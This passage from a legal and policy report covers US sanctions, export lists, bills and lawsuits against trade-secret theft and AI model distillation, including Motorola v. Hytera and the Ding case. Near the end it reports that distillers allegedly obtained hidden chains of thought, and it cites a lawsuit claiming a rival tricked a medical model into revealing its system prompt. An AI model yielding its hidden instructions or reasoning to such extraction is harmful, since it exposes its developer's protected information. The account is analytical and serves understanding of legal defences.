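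According to the State Department, MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for a stake in the company. The department also said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft, in a statement quoted by ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The "or" leaves open whether Zhisuan used Google's documents or just attracted investors by talking about Google's technology. There is still no reported evidence that anyone used the documents.

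The act also covers only theft since January 2023, and Ding made his first upload in May 2022. The sanctions can therefore be based only on the last four months of his uploads, and perhaps on the December 2023 downloads, which Chhabria doubted were theft.

ABC News reported that the Justice Department was appealing Ding's acquittal on the espionage charges, so an appeals court will have to consider the government's theory about his intentions.

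### Do the sanctions fill a gap or avoid a court?

Supporters of the act can point to long delays in court. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* argues that lawsuits and prosecutions are often inadequate when the company that benefited is overseas, and that sanctions may fill this gap. The Pangang case took 14 years from the charges against the companies to a dismissal, while Zhisuan was under sanctions less than nine months after the jury's verdict. The act also sensibly covers companies that exploit stolen technology for their own profit, since the victim suffers whether or not a government was involved.

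The objection to sanctions is that the executive can punish a company without proving its case. Foley & Lardner notes that the phrase "significant threat" gives officials wide discretion, and that joint-venture partners and suppliers could be exposed to sanctions if they use misappropriated secrets. A company might learn it has been sanctioned before it learns what evidence the government has. The October announcement may also have looked to some readers like an attempt to revive the accusation Chhabria had rejected.

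For Zhisuan, the objection is fairly weak. A jury convicted its founder, Ding, of stealing the secrets, and Judge Chhabria upheld those convictions. The acquittal concerned a benefit to the Chinese government, which the sanctions act does not mention. MiraclePlus has more reason to complain, because no court has considered whether it knew about the theft. Ding told investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology. That should have prompted questions, but an investor might have taken it as a boast about his experience. The State Department should publish what MiraclePlus knew, as far as it can without exposing sources.

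The sanctions may do Zhisuan little harm, because a small Chinese company with few American dealings has few assets the United States can freeze. They matter more to MiraclePlus, because its funds can't take American money and banks elsewhere may avoid them. The sanctions may also lead other investors to ask founders where their technology came from, which would be useful even if the sanctioned companies lose nothing.

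### Blacklists and China's answer

Officials can restrict exports to a company by putting it on the Entity List for acting against American security or foreign policy, whether or not it stole anything. When the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CyberScoop explained that applications for licences to supply the academy face a presumption of denial, while those for some companies working on supercomputers face a stricter policy of denial.

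*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by October 2026, the US had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to its Entity List for distillation. Z.ai was already listed for other reasons, but Anthropic says the company still queried Claude millions of times. Listing a developer would mainly make it harder for that developer to buy chips and software.

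The US Defense Department keeps a separate list of companies that it considers tied to China's military. On 8 June 2026 it added Alibaba and Baidu, among others. The department can't contract with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it also can't buy their products through third parties. Companies are listed for military ties, so Alibaba's listing is not evidence for the distillation accusations.

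On 22 June, China imposed restrictions on 56 American entities. It barred ten of them from receiving Chinese exports that have both civilian and military uses, and banned government purchases of products from the other 46. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* calls this a likely response to the military list and notes that most of the targets were defence companies, which already did little business with China. Beijing seems to have wanted to respond without escalating. After the October sanctions over Ding's case, it again promised "necessary measures" without specifying them.

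Companies on the Defense Department's military list can sue to have a judge review the evidence, but they live with the consequences of being listed while they wait. The phone maker Xiaomi won an order against its listing in 2021 under an earlier version of the law, but the drone maker DJI lost in 2025. Alibaba and the Chinese pharmaceutical company WuXi AppTec sued in June 2026.

### Bills against distillation

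These tools are poorly suited to distillation, because it is unclear whether a model's ordinary answers are trade secrets. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would address distillation directly by targeting foreign adversaries that extract technical features from closed American models. According to Just Security, the government would have to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and could then sanction them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April by 43 votes to none.

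The bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. Hansen also wants the government to put the Chinese companies involved on the Entity List. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants it changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research. This concern is reasonable because safety testing can look like distillation.

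A smaller bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The bill seems less likely to provoke China, but guidance alone won't punish anyone. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended imposing consequences for illicit extraction. It found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", although nobody has published a measurement of how much.

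### The China Initiative

The China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, was the broadest American attempt to prosecute Chinese theft. It included the Fujian Jinhua indictment and many cases against academics, which were often about undisclosed jobs or grants in China rather than stolen technology. *MIT Technology Review* found that only 19 of the 77 cases it identified included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act.

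Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian who taught engineering at the University of Tennessee, was the first of these academics to go on trial. Prosecutors charged him with fraud in 2020, alleging that he hid a part-time post at a Beijing university while receiving research money from NASA, which cannot legally fund collaboration with Chinese institutions. An FBI agent admitted at the trial that he had wrongly told the University of Tennessee that Hu had links to the Chinese military. The jury could not reach a verdict, and the judge acquitted Hu in September 2021. The judge found that even if Hu had hidden the post, there was no evidence that he meant to cheat NASA, which had received the research it paid for.

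In July 2021, prosecutors dropped visa fraud charges against five Chinese researchers accused of concealing military ties. According to VOA's *US Dismisses Visa Fraud Charges Against Chinese Scientists*, this followed the disclosure of a draft FBI analysis that questioned a main premise of the investigations. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. prosecutors move to drop cases against Chinese researchers* (2021) reported that prosecutors disputed the analysis's value as evidence but said they could not resolve the questions it raised before the first trial.

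The prosecutions frightened many scientists who were never charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. They found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving never do. But the study also found, from affiliations on published papers, that growing numbers of these scientists were returning to China, though some would have gone anyway for family or a better job.

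Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied a related campaign, the National Institutes of Health's investigations into scientists' undisclosed foreign ties. They compared American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to similar scientists whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After the investigations began, the work of those with partners in China attracted fewer citations. This is better evidence of harm than a survey, though the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the investigations from that of worsening relations with China.

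The Justice Department denied bias. It argued that the threat was real and that such prosecutions helped stop China from taking American technology. Its defenders can point to Xu's conviction and to that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist not of Chinese descent, who lied about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan. When the department ended the programme, it moved the work into a wider strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea, and said its National Security Division would supervise cases against academics more closely.

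The defence is persuasive about the threat but less so about the academics. Hiding a job in China can be a crime and a sign of something worse, but proving it does not show that anyone stole technology. The programme may even have helped China, because a scientist who moves there out of fear takes along years of experience, which is entirely legal.

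## What can the injured company do in court?

A company can sue anyone who stole or knowingly used its trade secrets, and it doesn't have to prove that a government was involved. It can win hundreds of millions of dollars, though a foreign defendant may take years to pay. Lawyers say in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* that AI companies increasingly bring such suits because other intellectual property law gives their technology little protection.

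The main American law the company can sue under is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). The company only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. If Google sued Ding, it would not have to prove anything about the Chinese government, so the timing problem that defeated the espionage charges against him would not matter.

### A claim step by step

Suppose the imaging start-up let the foreign state's hospitals run its model on their own servers, and a company owned by the same state then launched a very similar product.

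The start-up first has to say exactly what its secret is. "Our AI technology" is too vague, but the start-up could name the weights file, the code that prepares the scans and the radiologists' labels. It could also claim a particular combination of individually public techniques, which suits AI because researchers have published so many. But a narrower combination makes it easier for the rival to show that it built something different.

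Next, the start-up has to prove that it took reasonable, though not necessarily perfect, measures to protect the secret, such as access limits and confidentiality agreements.

Proving misappropriation is usually the hardest part. A similar product isn't enough, because the rival may have developed it independently, and neither is hiring a competitor's staff. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI over eight employees who left to join OpenAI at around the same time. A judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to "any misconduct by OpenAI", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI tried again and lost for good in June. It still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

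A company suing a Chinese rival has the same problem and less access to evidence. American courts let each side demand the other's documents, but China's Data Security Law requires companies to get official approval before giving a foreign court data stored in China.

If the start-up wins, the judge can order the rival to stop using the secret. The start-up can also recover its losses plus any of the rival's gains that those losses don't already cover, or a reasonable royalty instead. Faegre Drinker's *Trade Secret Remedies After Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corp. Ltd* (2024) discusses how to prove those gains. Generally, the start-up shows the rival's revenue from products that use the secret, and the rival has to prove what to deduct. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice the total as punishment. For example, suppose the start-up lost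 $4 million in profit and the rival made $10 million, $4 million of it from customers it took from the start-up. The start-up could recover its $4 million loss and the rival's other $6 million, plus up to $20 million more if the theft was wilful and malicious.

In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can have officers seize property containing the trade secret before the thief learns of the lawsuit. This might work for a laptop at an American airport, but not for a copy on a server in Shanghai.

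### What sharing does to the claim

A company can share a secret and keep it protected if the recipient has promised confidentiality, but the company must also follow the terms of their agreement. Convolve showed its disk-drive technology to Compaq and Seagate under a contract that required it to confirm in writing, within 20 days, that anything it disclosed orally was confidential. It didn't do this for some disclosures, and in 2013 an appeals court held that it had lost protection for them. The imaging start-up could easily make the same mistake after a board meeting with the fund's observer.

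Its contracts with partners and investors should:

- say what the recipient may use the information for, and whether that includes training a model;
- keep the duty of confidentiality in force for as long as the information is secret, and not just for three years;
- require the recipient to delete the material when the project ends, along with any model trained on it;
- allow the start-up to inspect the recipient's records;
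- choose a court or tribunal, and name an agent in the United States who can receive a lawsuit.

The start-up should refuse a "residuals" clause, which lets the recipient use whatever its staff remember. With that clause, an engineer working for the fund could read a design and later lawfully use it from memory.

In November 2025 the legal-research company Fastcase sued Alexi, an AI company that had licensed its data. According to Proskauer, the outcome may depend on what broad terms such as "internal research" and "training" allow. Alexi lost access to updated data and asked for an emergency order, which the court refused in December. An owner that supplies data continuously can cut it off without waiting for a verdict, but it has no such option after handing over a file of model weights.

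### Motorola against Hytera

Motorola Solutions, an American maker of two-way radios, sued its Chinese rival Hytera in March 2017 and is still collecting on the judgment. The courts have not found that the Chinese state was involved, but the case is the leading decision on how far the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) applies abroad.

Hytera had struggled for years to build a digital radio. It hired three Motorola engineers in Malaysia, two of whom took more than 10,000 technical documents, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). One engineer was secretly on both companies' payrolls and downloaded files to answer specific questions from Hytera. Small errors in Motorola's code later appeared in the same places in Hytera's code.

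The engineers worked in Malaysia for Hytera, a Chinese company that sold the radios around the world. American law applies to trade-secret theft abroad if someone commits "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. In July 2024, a federal appeals court in Chicago held that this rule also covers civil suits and that Hytera's promotion of the radios at American trade shows was such an act. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality* explains that Motorola did not have to prove that the trade shows caused any foreign sales, so it could recover Hytera's profits from sales worldwide.

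By this reasoning, a Chinese developer that promoted a model built on stolen secrets at a conference in San Francisco could owe damages for its sales in Europe and Asia. Other appeals courts don't have to follow the decision, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (2024) criticises it for stretching American law too far. Promotion at a trade show does seem a weak basis for awarding damages on worldwide sales.

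Motorola's copyright claim for foreign sales failed because it could not prove that the engineers had downloaded the code from its server in Illinois rather than from a copy of that server abroad. An AI developer that stores code in several countries needs logs that show which copy a thief used.

The jury awarded $764.6 million in 2020, which the judge cut to $543.7 million. The appeals court upheld the $407.4 million awarded for the trade secrets, two-thirds of it punitive, but ordered a substantial reduction in the $136.3 million awarded for copyright infringement.

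Collecting the money has been slow. Hytera's two American subsidiaries went bankrupt. During the pandemic, the trial judge declined to ban sales worldwide and instead set a royalty of $80.32 a radio. Hytera made the first large royalty payment, about $49 million, only after the court held it in contempt in 2023 and was ready to stop its radio sales everywhere.

Hytera also launched new radios without paying royalties on them. It said it had redesigned them "from the ground up", but it started from code that the engineer leading the redesign admitted was "not clean". In August 2025 the court ordered Hytera to pay $70.5 million in royalties and interest on those radios, and Hytera has appealed.

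Meanwhile, Hytera had asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that its new radios used none of Motorola's secrets. Motorola learned of that suit more than a year later. In April 2024 the American court banned Hytera's radio sales worldwide and fined the company $1 million a day until it withdrew the suit, according to Motorola Solutions' *Hytera Continues to Use Stolen Trade Secrets*. An appeals court suspended both measures two weeks later.

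By July 2026 Hytera had paid $232 million towards the judgment, according to Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera*. Jiemian's *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case* reports that Hytera had paid $258 million by January, but that total appears to include about $61 million in royalties.

Hytera seems to have paid mainly because it wanted to keep selling abroad. A Chinese AI developer that sells only in China would have much less reason to pay. The time a lawsuit takes is also a problem, because radios can stay on sale for a decade, while a leading AI model may be out of date within a year.

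### Keeping the product out of the country

The US International Trade Commission (ITC) can ban imports of goods made with stolen trade secrets if the imports injure an American industry. It doesn't award money, but it usually decides in about a year and a half. Customs officers enforce the ban at the border, so the company doesn't have to find the defendant's assets.

A company can get an import ban even if the theft took place entirely abroad, for example through a leak from a foreign licensee. Amsted, an American company, had licensed its process for casting railway wheels to a Chinese foundry. Another Chinese company, TianRui, hired nine of the foundry's employees and began making wheels with the process. The ITC banned imports of the wheels, and an appeals court upheld the ban in 2011.

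The ITC can't help much against a downloadable model. In 2015 the same appeals court ruled that the ITC can block only physical things. The case concerned digital models of teeth that a company in Pakistan sent to Texas over the internet. If a rival built the imaging start-up's stolen model into hospital scanners, the ITC could stop the scanners at the port. If the rival let American hospitals download the model or use it online, there would be no physical import for the ITC to block.

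### Suing a foreign state or its companies

Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, a company can't sue a foreign state in an American court unless an exception applies. The most useful exception covers commercial activity with a close enough connection to the United States, such as a direct effect there. If a foreign health ministry licensed a company's model and then broke the licence, the company could probably sue, because the ministry was acting as a customer.

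The injured company probably couldn't sue a foreign state over a hack by that state's intelligence service. Elliott Broidy, an American businessman, accused Qatar of hacking his emails and taking trade secrets. In 2020 an appeals court held that Qatar was immune even if the accusation was true, because spying of this kind is not commercial activity. A separate exception to immunity, for wrongs committed in the United States, generally doesn't help against hackers who work from abroad. A company may therefore find it hardest to sue over the thefts that a state most clearly ordered.

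State-owned companies are easier to sue. Many of them, like the Pangang companies, don't qualify for immunity. Those that do usually lose it when they sell products made with the stolen technology.

A company that wins against the state itself may still collect nothing. Courts can generally seize a foreign state's property in the United States only if the state uses it commercially and the property has some connection to the claim. Embassies and central-bank reserves are almost always protected from seizure, and a state-owned company doesn't normally have to pay the state's debts. A partner can avoid many of these problems with a contract in which the state waives its immunity from both lawsuits and seizure of its property.

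### Arbitration, Chinese courts and Europe

Joint-venture contracts often require private arbitration of disputes. China and more than 170 other countries and territories have joined a 1958 treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. But Chinese courts have enforced only a few American court judgments, and China's top court has told judges that they may refuse damages well above the actual loss. Under that guidance, they could refuse to enforce most of Motorola's trade-secret award.

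Arbitrators have power only over the parties to the contract. If the joint-venture partner gives the secret to a third company, the owner has to sue that company separately. The contract should let the owner ask a court for emergency orders, because appointing arbitrators can take weeks. Arbitrating in Hong Kong has an advantage because, since 2019, parties there have been able to ask mainland Chinese courts to freeze assets or preserve evidence.

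American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, tried both arbitration and the Chinese courts. Its largest customer, the partly state-owned wind-turbine maker Sinovel, had obtained American Superconductor's control software by recruiting one of the company's engineers in Austria. Starting in 2011, American Superconductor sought about $1.2 billion in China. It settled for $57.5 million in 2018, six months after an American jury convicted Sinovel of the theft.

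Chinese law has since become more favorable to owners. An owner that shows it protected its secret and produces initial evidence of theft can shift much of the burden of proof to the defendant, and courts can multiply damages by up to five for malicious theft. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court ordered the electric-car maker WM Motor to pay its rival Geely about 640 million yuan ($88 million) over stolen chassis technology. But both companies are Chinese, and WM Motor was already insolvent. An American company suing a state-backed developer in Beijing would probably have a harder time, especially if officials had ordered the theft.

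The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 requires member states to offer injunctions and compensation, but not punitive damages. Courts can also stop imports of goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, if the seller knew or should have known about the theft. It is unclear whether a downloaded model counts as "goods".

### Which claims fit distillation?

No American developer appears to have sued any of the Chinese companies it accuses of distillation. The possible claims vary a lot in strength.

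| Claim | What helps the developer | Main weakness | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms of use | The terms forbid using outputs to train rival models | Resellers, false names and hard-to-prove losses | Fair |
| Trade secrets in ordinary answers | Automated collection on a huge scale | The developer sells the answers to the public | Weak |
| Trade secrets in the hidden chain of thought | Encryption and other protective measures | No court has ruled on it | Fairly good |
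| Computer-access law | New false accounts after a ban, or stolen access keys | Recovery limited mostly to the cost of responding | Good, but for little money |
| Copyright in outputs | Very little | No human author, and users usually own any rights | Very weak |

The injured company can easily describe a breach of its terms, but recovering damages for it is hard. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that layers of accounts and intermediaries make it hard to show who agreed. SenseTime, for example, allegedly bought its transcripts from data vendors.

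Copyright law may also defeat a developer's contract claims. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model outputs and weights are largely not copyrightable, and that federal copyright law may override private contracts meant to control them. They expect terms against competition to be harder to enforce than terms against harmful uses. In 2024 a judge in California rejected X's claims against a company that scraped its users' posts for a similar reason. A developer would have a stronger case if it relied on false identities and evaded bans, which concern access, rather than on ownership of the text.

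Trade-secret lawyers disagree about whether collecting a model's ordinary answers in bulk can be improper. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* cites *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a bot collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. An appeals court held in 2020 that collecting data on that scale could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, replies that the quotes came from a proprietary database, whereas a distiller gets the same kind of answers as any customer. Sokhansanj has the better argument, because the bot copied a database that already existed, while a model writes its answers on request.

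He accepts that the case would be different if distillers could obtain hidden chains of thought, but wrote in July that there was no evidence they could. Anthropic's September report alleges that four companies obtained them. If Anthropic can prove this, it has a much stronger trade-secret claim than anyone had in July.

In February 2025 OpenEvidence, an American medical-AI company, sued its Canadian rival Pathway Medical for allegedly tricking its model into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. Pathway replied that the prompt could not be secret if any member of the public could get it by asking. The case might have settled whether such a prompt can be a trade secret, but it ended without a ruling. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims but kept the contract claim, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*. It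 withdrew the suit in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, had bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025)). OpenEvidence settled another suit, against Veracity Health, and its suit against Doximity appears to have produced no ruling on the question.

Pathway's argument goes too far, because a trick that gets past a safeguard is different from an ordinary question. But a developer that relies only on instructing its model not to reveal information may struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to protect that information, and encryption is better evidence of such steps.

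Under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, does not normally cover someone who uses permitted access for a forbidden purpose. But it can cover someone who gets back in after being shut out. In 2016 an appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet address. Opening thousands of new accounts after a ban looks similar, and using stolen access keys looks worse. The developer could get an injunction and recover the cost of investigating, but probably not the value of what the rival's model learned.

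### What a court can't undo

A judge can order a company to delete stolen files, and probably any model trained on them, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act allows orders "requiring affirmative actions" to protect a secret. The US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete models in settlements over personal data, including a 2021 settlement in which the photo app Everalbum had to delete face-recognition models developed with users' photos. No court appears to have ordered the deletion of a leading AI model in a trade-secret case.

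Deleting only the training files may not be enough. Beck Reed Riden also describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into full text reproduced as much as 85 to 90% of some copyrighted books. A model trained on a stolen design document might repeat it just as accurately.

Courts disagree about whether a trained model is a copy of its training data, which affects whether a court can order the model destroyed under copyright law. In November 2025 an English court held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes. A Munich court ruled the same month that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics. A trade-secret owner can avoid this question because it only has to show that the defendant used the secret to build the model.

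Nobody can easily check whether a foreign company has obeyed a court order. More than ten years after the thefts from Motorola, Hytera still had over 1,600 of the stolen documents in its databases.

If the thief publishes the weights, a court can order American websites to remove them but can't reach every copy on private computers. The thief still owes damages. Anyone who downloads the file without reason to know that it was stolen has not misappropriated anything, and once the weights are widely available they are no longer secret. In 2004 a California appeals court refused to uphold an injunction against someone who had posted software for unlocking DVDs, because the software had by then spread widely online. An injunction is therefore most useful in the days between the theft and publication, when the owner often doesn't know about the theft.
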